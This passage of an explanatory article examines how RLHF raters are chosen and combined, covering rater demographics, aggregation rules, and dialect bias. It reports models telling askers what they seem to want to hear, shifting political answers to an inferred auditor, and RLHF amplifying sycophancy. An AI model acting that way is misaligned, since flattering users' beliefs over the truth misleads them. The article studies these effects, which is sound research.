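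The researchers also selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people, matched on age, gender and ethnicity. They warn readers not to treat it as representative.

Varied raters are of limited use if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine telling a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the data doesn't record her preference. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included at least one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They used this method for Community Alignment, so its raters compared answers that differed more in the values they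 expressed.

### Whose values the instructions record

Community Alignment's raters were told, under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", to ignore what they thought the company might value. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters a policy to apply, and changed it during the project. While they were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A conscientious rater could have preferred a helpful but slightly risky answer in one phase and marked it down in the next, even though her own opinion of it had not changed.

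xAI went further in the guidelines for its "AI tutors", the raters who train its chatbot Grok. The Business Insider investigation that Business Ghana carried describes documents still in use in early 2025. Some of the ten principles are ones that any chatbot company might adopt, such as "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". The worked examples are more pointed. One sample answer said that racism against white people is possible, then added "however" and a passage on systemic racism. xAI rated it a violation of its principles on the ground that "however" weakened what should have been "a hard yes". A tutor who follows that example will mark such answers down whatever her own politics, so recruiting a more representative set of tutors would barely change the ratings.

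The instructions raters receive may also affect who stays in the job. Four xAI workers told Business Insider that the training methods seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one of them thought the process was designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. These are anonymous impressions, and another worker with previous experience in the industry called the job "very normal work". Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told the reporters that little is known about how OpenAI or Meta train their chatbots on polarizing issues. This makes it hard to tell how unusual xAI's guidelines were.

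It is also unclear how much the guidelines contributed to Grok's politics. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports a study in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 races. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so the sources it retrieved seem to explain much of the result. The researchers also found extra instructions hidden in some of the requests, and the study did not isolate any effect of the tutors.

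### What companies disclose, and when they ask the public

Since 2022, companies have published little about their raters that compares with OpenAI's table of 19 people. The 2026 statements from Anthropic and Google about human feedback describe the work or the type of data, but not the raters' ages, nationalities or politics. News reports give some details about xAI. In September 2025, the company laid off about 500 people, a third of its annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* adds that xAI was eliminating most of its generalist tutor roles and planned to hire more specialists. Staff had just taken skills tests meant to determine their future roles. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, Musk told SpaceX employees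 that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their own contributions, and called them the AI's "parents". Any values Grok picks up from that material will be those of one company's staff.

Ordinary users who click to give feedback are a much wider pool than paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) says that OpenAI's opening to the public made the people who give feedback much more diverse, since users in 193 countries could give it by January 2024. But the users who click have selected themselves, so the formula for self-selection applies to them as much as to paid raters.

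Another option is to consult the public about the rules instead of the answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind Anthropic's early dataset, suggested that an independent organization could collect preference data under a governance structure that gave more of society a say. Under the existing arrangement, it said, private companies decided "in an opaque manner".

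In a more modest effort in 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour) and changed some of the rules. Consulting people about rules is cheaper than having them rate every answer, and anyone can read the resulting rules. In both exercises, though, the company learned what the public thought but kept the authority to decide what to do about it.

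### Experts, insiders or a sample of the public

Developers can have good reasons to choose raters who do not represent the public at all. On a question about drug doses or computer code, a random sample of citizens mostly adds error. Raters who apply a company's policy give more consistent data, and the company remains responsible for that policy. A representative pool also reproduces the population's prejudices in proportion, and a developer may reasonably refuse to train on them. Representative pools are also expensive to recruit. Meta paid up to $90 an hour and still could not match its raters to the population on education.

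The argument is weaker when people dispute the company's own judgment. If OpenAI's researchers failed to notice that a phrase was offensive to some group, candidates who did notice would have lost points on the agreement test. Raters chosen that way cannot warn the company about what its researchers miss, however diligent they are. A sample of the public can reveal these oversights if the developer lets people give their own judgments and records who disagreed.

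Few requests to a chatbot are openly about values, so a developer could use experts or trained staff for most ratings and pay for a carefully chosen sample of the public only where values are in dispute. In the data that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, raters marked 7.7% of prompts as requesting opinionated content and 1.1% as requesting a moral judgment. But it is hard to find all the prompts where values are in dispute. For example, religious and secular raters may want quite different replies to a message from someone who is grieving, even though it does not look like a moral question.

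## How the mix of raters changes the trained model

Balanced rater pools are expensive, so developers need to know how much a trained model would change if different people had rated its answers. The most direct test is to have different groups rate the same answers, train a separate copy of the same model on each group's ratings, and compare the copies.

### The same models, trained on different groups

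Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, ran this test with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a small open model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. In 85% of cases, the people who rated an answer did not all give it the same score.

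Some groups gave systematically different ratings:

- Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and 21% lower odds of giving a higher rating for stereotypical bias.
- Conservatives had 28% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more sensitive, and 27% higher odds for emotional awareness.
- Black raters had 58% higher odds than white raters for sensitivity, and 44% higher odds for emotional awareness.
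- People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those under 31 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness.

Differences in odds sound bigger than they are. If 30% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18% lower odds for men would mean that about 26% of men agreed.

Most of the 70 comparisons between groups that Ali and colleagues report showed no clear difference. Seven reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce three or four. Four of the seven were strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity.

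For the training experiment, the researchers chose three pairs of rater groups whose ratings had differed. They took equal numbers of ratings from each group and used DPO to fine-tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers on a 100-point scale. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. The choice of group made a measurable difference only in the quality covered by the ratings used in training. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

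Conservatives and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, yet their ratings produced models with less of it. One possible reason is that generous raters approve of answers that stricter raters would reject, so the model learns less about what to improve. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which judged the models, may score emotional awareness more as white liberals do, which would by itself raise the scores of models trained on white or liberal raters. The researchers compared the judge with two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but that does not show whether conservative or Black users would agree with the experts. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about which raters produce a better model, though it is good evidence that raters change the model.

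Raters in the same group also often disagreed, so a model trained on "conservative" ratings, for example, learns from conflicting judgments. On toxicity, chance-corrected agreement within each group ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, where 1 is complete agreement.

### Changing the method instead of the raters

Ali and colleagues also tested different ways of using ratings from the same pool of raters. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

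| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 24.2 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 22.5 |
| Every rating except neutral ones, two-point scale | 19.8 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
| Most common rating for each answer | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 14.6 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

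The researchers report that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority vote, and that the five-point scale worked 22% better than the two-point scale. These percentages are relative, so they can't be compared directly with the difference of 3.4 to 5.0 points between groups. Measured in points, keeping every rating beat majority vote by 8.4, roughly twice the difference between groups. The five-point scale gained 4.4 points over the two-point scale, about the same as changing the raters.

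The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting throws it away. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the problem may be how this particular vote worked. Answers had about three raters on average, who chose among five options, so ties were common. The researchers broke them at random, which would explain why majority voting did barely better than taking one rater's opinion. Only about 15% of the answers had unanimous ratings, which explains why models trained on just those answers did poorly, since they had little to learn from.

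The training algorithm also made a large difference. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 2.0 points on the same amount of data.

### Groups differ little, people differ a lot

Other evidence suggests that demographic groups may hardly differ on some questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas, and the researchers counted how often raters favoured the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally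 controlled action.

These rates were similar across nationality, age and gender. For example, women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, and the rate was 42% in both England and the United States. The largest gap between age groups was for empathy, at 47% for people under 35 and 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

This finding conflicts with Ali and colleagues' results less than it might seem to. Their prompts were about gender, a topic on which men and women have more reason to disagree, and the differences were still modest. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not break down their results by politics or ethnicity, and most of their raters were American or British. Their averages could also hide disagreements, since two groups could each choose the empathetic action 42% of the time but in different dilemmas. They did not train a model on the ratings, so their study can only suggest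 that changing the demographic mix would have little effect on advice of this kind.

Individual raters can disagree even when group averages are stable. On many of the dilemmas, the ten raters were split almost evenly. In the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues also found that people who asked the models essentially the same question preferred different answers. One such question was "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked in some form. If most disagreement is between individuals, demographic quotas capture only a little of it, and having enough raters becomes more important.

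### Letting different panels choose the model

PRISM also ranked 21 finished language models by how often participants preferred each one's answers, and the ranking changed depending on which participants were counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans were counted. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small model from Mistral rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this regional movement may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people also gave noisy rankings in which the top ten models were hard to separate.

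The results also depended on what participants talked about. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well when participants raised controversial topics and worse when they could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Developers who recruit a representative sample of the public could therefore still pick the wrong model if the conversations cover an unrepresentative set of topics.

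Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Panels of 100 American men made worse choices for the American population than mixed panels of the same size. But panels of 100 white Americans made better choices for the population on average than representative panels while leaving non-white people worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would miss.

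No panel could have chosen a model that everyone liked best. Each participant compared up to four models at a time, and even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite. These were choices among existing models, so they show how much a panel's decision can matter, but not how far its ratings would change a model during training.

### Models that vary less than people

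Models' answers vary much less than people's preferences, although the two should vary roughly equally if a model learned the full range of its raters' preferences. In the Meta survey of 15,000 people described earlier, Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested 21 models on the same everyday requests. People's choices ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. In English, nearly all the models' scores were both secular and self-expressive, as were only 41% of people's scores. This pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional values in Hindi.

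The models' advice on the dilemmas shows the same narrowing. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that when people were evenly divided, a model asked the same question 20 times gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so another company's model would usually have given the same advice. The researchers warn that a model with millions of users can push all of them in one direction on a question that divides people, though they do not claim that a chatbot should pick its advice at random to match the public.

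Changing the raters may have little effect on the model unless the candidate answers are varied. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge pick the answer in each comparison that better expressed a chosen value, such as traditional belief, as if every rater wanted the same thing. They then used these choices to steer a model in four ways, including DPO. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time, close to chance. When one model had written deliberately varied candidates, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

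Even a pool made up entirely of traditional raters could leave a model almost as secular as before if the candidate answers are too alike. A developer who adds conservative or religious raters and sees no change in the model should check whether the answers differed enough before concluding that raters don't matter.

### Political leanings after preference training

The best-known claim about raters' influence concerns politics. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes studies, including one by Santurkar and colleagues from 2023, in which researchers gave language models opinion surveys and political quizzes. Models trained to follow instructions tended to lean further left than their base models. Casper and colleagues suspected a selection effect among OpenAI's raters partly because of such findings.

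Later models still lean left on these tests, but part of the lean depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), their scores ranged from −1.23 to −0.42. When the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved right eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. This may be partly because the models already answer much like Democrats, so they have less room to move left.

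As the title suggests, the models may be treating anyone who gives a chatbot a political quiz as probably on the left, and giving answers that such a person would agree with. Raters could cause this too, by preferring answers that agree with them. People of all political views share that preference, so replacing liberal raters with conservative ones would not remove the effect.

There are at least two other explanations for the lean. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes it mainly to the text models learn from before raters are involved, noting that models with different designs and training methods lean in much the same direction. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of making a model helpful, honest and harmless already contain assumptions closer to left-wing principles. If so, conservative raters who faithfully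 applied those aims would also push a model left. But "inevitable" is too strong, because a developer can define harm differently. xAI's guidelines for Grok, for example, contain very different instructions.

Comparing a model before and after preference training helps separate these causes. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) does this with a model trained on preferences without a reinforcement learning loop. It concludes that the training gave only shallow alignment and left the base model's partisan structure intact. This fits the view that much of a model's politics comes from the text it was first trained on, and that later training mostly changes its surface behavior.

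A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the raters' effect, because the instructions, prompts and candidate answers also influence the model at the same stage. Isolating it would take the design Ali and colleagues used, with political opinions as the outcome instead of toxicity and emotional awareness. Without such an experiment, the claim that liberal raters made chatbots liberal is plausible but unproven.

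### Why a representative pool is not enough

Even if the raters matched the population exactly and compared suitably varied answers, training could still produce a result that most raters oppose, because training on comparisons implicitly uses a voting rule to combine their preferences.

Suppose a user asks what to do after an argument with her sister. Answer A advises her to call tonight, B to write a letter, and C to wait a few weeks. A share p of raters rank the answers A, B, C, from best to worst. The rest prefer a slower approach and rank them B, C, A. The developer shows raters each of the three pairs equally often.

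A share p of the raters prefer A to both B and C, so A's average win rate is p. The remaining 1 − p prefer both B and C to A, and all raters prefer B to C. B's average win rate is therefore ((1 − p) + 1)/2, or 1 − p/2, and C's is (1 − p)/2.

| Answer | Average win rate | If p = 60% | If p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (call tonight) | p | 60% | 70% |
| B (write a letter) | 1 − p/2 | 70% | 65% |
| C (wait) | (1 − p)/2 | 20% | 15% |

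When p is 60%, B has the highest average, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. A's average is higher than B's only when p > 1 − p/2, or p > 2/3.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by their average win rate. They call this average the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Their proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any reward, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers.

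The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry formula. Three answers have three win rates between them but only two independent reward gaps, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The reward model usually cannot match every pair, so it settles for the best overall fit. At that point, for each answer a,

sum over b of (actual share preferring a to b) = sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

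The model's predictions match each answer's average win rate, though they can be wrong about individual pairs. Raising an answer's reward raises every term on the right-hand side, so the answer with the highest average win rate has the highest reward.

Solving these equations for p = 60% gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 0.1 would make it about 21 times as likely to give B as A. The model would learn to give the answer that most raters like less, even though the raters represent the population perfectly.

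The outcome also depends on C, even though C is nobody's favourite. If the developer had asked only about A and B, A would have won. B gains its advantage from the pairs in which it beats C. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the winner, even with the same raters.

B could still be the right answer, since no rater puts it last, whereas 40% put A last. Suppose raters in the majority value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the others value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. B then averages 9.4 and A only 6. Now suppose the majority value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the others value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A still averages 6, but B averages just 1.4. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so they lead to the same reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical scores instead recovers the average value, though only if one person's 9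 means much the same as another's.

They also describe a case in which the stakes are very unequal. A company trains a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from richer families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority saves a little reading time, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The customers in this example are richer than students in general, but even a representative pool would have the same problem if low-income students were a minority of the population.

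### Other ways to combine ratings

Developers can choose another rule for combining ratings, and in the sister example the choice decides the outcome.

| Rule | Result at p = 60% | Result at p = 90% | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all comparisons | B | A | Comparisons only |
| Majority vote on each pair | A | A | Several raters for every pair |
| Highest average value | Depends on strength of feeling | Depends on strength of feeling | Scores that are comparable between people |
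| Best result for the worst-off group | B | B | Each rater's group |
| Follow a randomly chosen rater | A 60%, B 40% | A 90%, B 10% | A model that keeps the raters' proportions |

If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, a majority vote labels A as the better response and discards the preference of the other 40%. Developers often can't use majority vote because they lack judgments from several raters on the same prompt. HH-RLHF and PRISM had only one rater per prompt, while Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts.

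The worst-off rule scores each answer by its rank in the group that likes it least. A is last for one group and C is last for the other, so B wins whatever the size of the groups. This protects a minority when the majority is indifferent, as the low-income students needed. But B would still win if 99% of raters wanted A, and someone has to decide which groups count. The low agreement that Ali and colleagues found within groups makes that decision harder, because a rule that protects conservatives as a group protects an average view that many conservatives don't hold.

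Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare rules for individuals instead of groups. They prove that pooled RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. The proof assumes that how much a person likes an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training.

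This result and the Borda result both follow from the same matching of averages, although they seem to conflict. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would, which corresponds to β = 1 in the earlier formula. Developers usually optimize much harder, which shifts the output towards the answer with the highest reward, the Borda winner.

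Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment raters from 15 features of the answers. They used these estimates to compare who gains and loses under pooled RLHF, the random-rater rule and a rule that maximizes total welfare. Each rule left some people worse off than a coin flip between the two answers would have. The researchers then maximized total welfare while guaranteeing every individual a minimum. This lowered average welfare, and raising the minimum lowered it further. Setting the minimum as high as possible turns this into a worst-off rule for individuals. The results depend on how well the 15 features describe what people want, and the researchers don't claim that 15 are enough.

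Another option is to record the disagreement and decide later how to handle it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method trains the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which mixes ratings from people told to prefer helpful answers with ratings from people told to prefer harmless ones. The reward model's input does not include which instruction a rater had. The model predicted a wide range of scores for answers on which the two aims clashed. Penalizing wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

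Caution suits that case because a dangerous answer can do serious harm. The same caution about politics or religion would steer a model away from anything that divides people, including answers that a minority badly needs. Keeping every rating, as Ali and colleagues did, does not solve this problem either, because ordinary DPO still uses its own built-in rule to combine those ratings into one model.

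Rules that protect individuals have another drawback when some ratings are insincere. In the Community Alignment test, a few raters whose preferences were hard to satisfy accounted for most of the lost welfare. A saboteur who reversed every judgment could look like one of them, and the rule would then give everyone else worse results to protect the saboteur's fake preferences.

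## Harmful bias in raters and how it is detected

Training on everyone's ratings includes the prejudiced ones, so a developer needs a way to tell prejudice from a minority view worth keeping. One test is whether a rater's judgment changes with something irrelevant to what the developer wants the ratings to capture. If it does, the judgment is harmfully biased.

Suppose a developer wants to know which posts are insulting. Two people post the same complaint about a late bus, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. A rater who marks only the second post as insulting has reacted to the dialect. But if two raters disagree about whether a joke about bus drivers is insulting, their disagreement is legitimate, because both may be judging what the developer asked about.

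In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) write of raters' "sensitivity" rather than "bias", which they argue implies a correct label that hate speech often lacks. That is a good reason not to call a rater biased just for being far from the average. But finding bias in the bus example doesn't require a correct label, because it involves comparing one rater's judgments with each other. It only requires deciding that dialect should not matter. Sachdeva and colleagues make a similar decision when they reject any sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy.

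### Slurs, religion and insults close to home

Members of some groups use slurs about themselves in a friendly way, and a rater from outside the group may mistake this for hate. The writer's identity changes what the words mean, so a sensible target for the ratings would take it into account, even if that means rating identical words differently. A rater who doesn't know about the friendly use has the right goal but lacks knowledge. She would be biased if she understood it and still marked it as hateful, while accepting the same kind of teasing among her own friends. Often no rater can tell whether the writer belongs to the group, because a social media comment rarely reveals who wrote it.

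Suppose a rater marks down an answer about contraception because his religion forbids it. As with the conservative rater who marked down an answer about gun control, whether his rating is misaligned depends on what he was hired to do. Changing which religion a response mentions helps show whether he is applying a principle or is prejudiced. If he objects to a joke about his own faith but accepts the same joke about another, and the target is to treat religions alike, his rating is biased.

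A rater who is harsher on insults to her own group also fails a swap test, but her failure is harder to interpret. An insult with a violent history against one group may be nearly meaningless when aimed at another, so the two versions are not really equivalent, and she may know that history better than other raters do. Sachdeva and colleagues consider such sensitivity desirable when it protects minorities. The swap test shows that the group affected her judgment, but whether it should have depends on what the ratings are meant to measure.

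### What raters believe and what they call toxic

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Participants then answered questionnaires, including one on racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. Those who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Squaring these correlations suggests that racist beliefs statistically account for about a quarter of the variation between raters in offensiveness ratings and a third in racism ratings.

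A rater's own race mattered much less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, which is closer to how companies build datasets. The link with racist beliefs was still there but weaker. Conservative raters and those who scored high on racist beliefs were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

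All the participants had the same instructions, so these differences came from the raters. But the instructions asked for personal perceptions and did not define toxicity, which left plenty of room for the raters' attitudes to influence their ratings. Detailed guidelines might have reduced the differences, as they did in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

Attitudes to women show a similar pattern. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 crowdworkers label 30 tweets each for misogynistic hate speech. Workers' sexist attitudes, politics and personality traits affected how many tweets they marked as hateful and how often they agreed with expert labels. Three of the researchers, including a specialist in the law on discrimination and free speech, provided the expert labels, and they acknowledge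 that these labels are not the truth.

Missing information can produce the same bias without any hostile belief. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was in. At least part of the bias therefore came from how the task was set up, which the developer could fix without replacing any raters.

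### Do reward models mark down a dialect?

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which RLHF depends on, using 1,843 prompts that each had a better and a worse answer. They then used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English and ran the test again. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in the translated version it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

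All 17 models also scored the standard English version of an answer above its translation into African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six models favoured standard English, while nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. The translation rules may have produced odd sentences that would score badly in any dialect. The human-written pairs are also a limited test because they were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

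Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy is partly due to preference datasets containing little African American English, which gives reward models few examples to learn from. This could happen even if the raters weren't prejudiced.

A later test suggests the pattern is less uniform. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems, with the same correct answers, in standard English and African American English. Eight showed a significant gap between the dialects, but the gaps were small and their direction depended on the task. Pooled across models, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in African American English. If raters had simply taught the models to score African American English lower, the gap should have favored standard English on every task.

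Elle also tested nine base models, which had not yet been through preference training. African American English was harder for all nine to predict, so some of the difficulty exists before raters are involved. Elle did not train any models, so the experiments can't show how much each stage contributes.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did run a training experiment, though on values instead of dialect. They built reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama versions ranked words about achievement and independence relatively higher, while the Gemma versions favored words about relationships. The gap shrank during training but remained after the main run, which used about 77,000 comparisons.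 Mitigating it took roughly 100,000, and even then both models still differed from a third, Qwen.

The raters were the same, so they cannot have caused the difference. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) also suspect that pretraining is responsible, because four models from two families diverged from the ratings of the same demographic groups. That evidence is weaker, since all four had already been tuned to follow instructions. A test with Ali and colleagues' design could show whether raters add to a reward model's bias against a dialect.

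### Finding a biased rater

The simplest method is to test the raters with matched pairs:

1. Write pairs of items that differ only in the suspect feature, such as dialect.
2. Mix them into ordinary work, far enough apart that raters don't notice the match, and vary which version comes first.
3. Compare each rater's average for the two versions.
4. Include some pairs in which one version merely has typing errors, to check whether raters dislike the dialect or any text that looks careless.

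The fourth step uses a control that Elle applied to language models. By one measure of how text affects training, rewriting a passage in African American English disrupted the base models about as much as deleting 15% of its letters.

Matched pairs are hard to write for insults, and a developer may only have ratings that already exist. Item response theory, which testing experts developed for exams, offers another way. Just as an exam board can estimate how hard a question is and how able a student is from the same set of answers, a developer can estimate how hateful a comment is and how strict each rater is. Sachdeva and colleagues use this model:

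log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that rater j gives comment n a rating of k rather than k − 1. θ_n is how hateful the comment is. δ_i is the difficulty of survey question i, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect. α_j is the rater's severity, and τ_k accounts for some steps on the scale being rarer than others. A more severe rater gives *fewer* high hate ratings, just as a severe examiner gives fewer high marks.

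A severe rater is not necessarily prejudiced, because they may treat all groups alike. To detect bias, the researchers add a term, β_jm, for how much more readily rater j gives high ratings when a comment targets group m. Specialists call this differential rater functioning. It is related to differential item functioning, a check for exam questions that are harder for one group than for equally able people in another.

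Three imaginary raters judge whether each comment is hateful, answering yes or no. Every comment has θ = 1, and δ and τ are zero. Half the comments insult group G and half insult group H.

| Rater | Severity (α) | β for G | β for H | "Hateful" for G | "Hateful" for H | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Ben | 0.5 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 79% | 43% | 61% |
| Cleo | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 38% | 38% | 38% |

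For Ben and group G, the log-odds are 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, a probability of 79%. A check on overall rates would flag Cleo, who is even-handed, and pass Ben, whose total is almost the same as Ann's.

Detecting Ben's lean takes a fair amount of data. With 50 comments about each group, his lean would be about 3.6 times its standard error, which is convincing. With ten about each, it would be only 1.6 times, which could easily be chance. Detecting a smaller lean would take far more comments.

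Sachdeva and colleagues studied 50,000 comments and 10,000 raters, of whom 4,276 were Black or white and had rated comments about both groups. For the typical Black rater, the odds of a higher hate rating were 1.42 times as large when a comment targeted Black people instead of white people. For the typical white rater, they were 0.97 times as large. But individuals varied widely within both groups, and each had judged at most about six such comments, answering ten questions about each one. The study is good evidence about groups of raters, but most individual leans could not be told apart from zero, so it is a poor basis for dismissing any particular rater.

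All of them used the same questions, so the difference between the groups probably comes from the raters. But which group is right can't be determined from the figures.

The model also can't detect a bias that all the raters share, because it estimates how hateful a comment is from the same ratings it uses to assess the raters. If every rater is harsher on African American English, the model will overestimate how hateful comments in that dialect are, and no rater will stand out. Matched pairs would still expose the bias because both comments in a pair have the same content.

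Ordinary quality checks miss a rater like Ben because he is consistent, like the rater who misread "helpful", and if other raters share his prejudice, he also agrees with them. Gold questions catch him only if they involve the groups he treats differently and whoever wrote the answers doesn't share his view. Even then, if 5% of the gold questions concern group G and he gets a third of those wrong, his overall accuracy falls by less than two percentage points.

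### Rewarding agreement

The same test works for a user's opinion. If a user asks a factual question and adds a wrong guess, the guess should not change which answer is best. Human raters are swayed by such guesses, and models trained on their choices can become sycophantic.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters may prefer these answers because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. In the second case, the model learns to flatter the raters' own views.

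Shapira and colleagues analyse how this bias reaches the model, using pairs of answers in which one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They prove that, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' preferences, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, averaged over all such pairs, are above zero.

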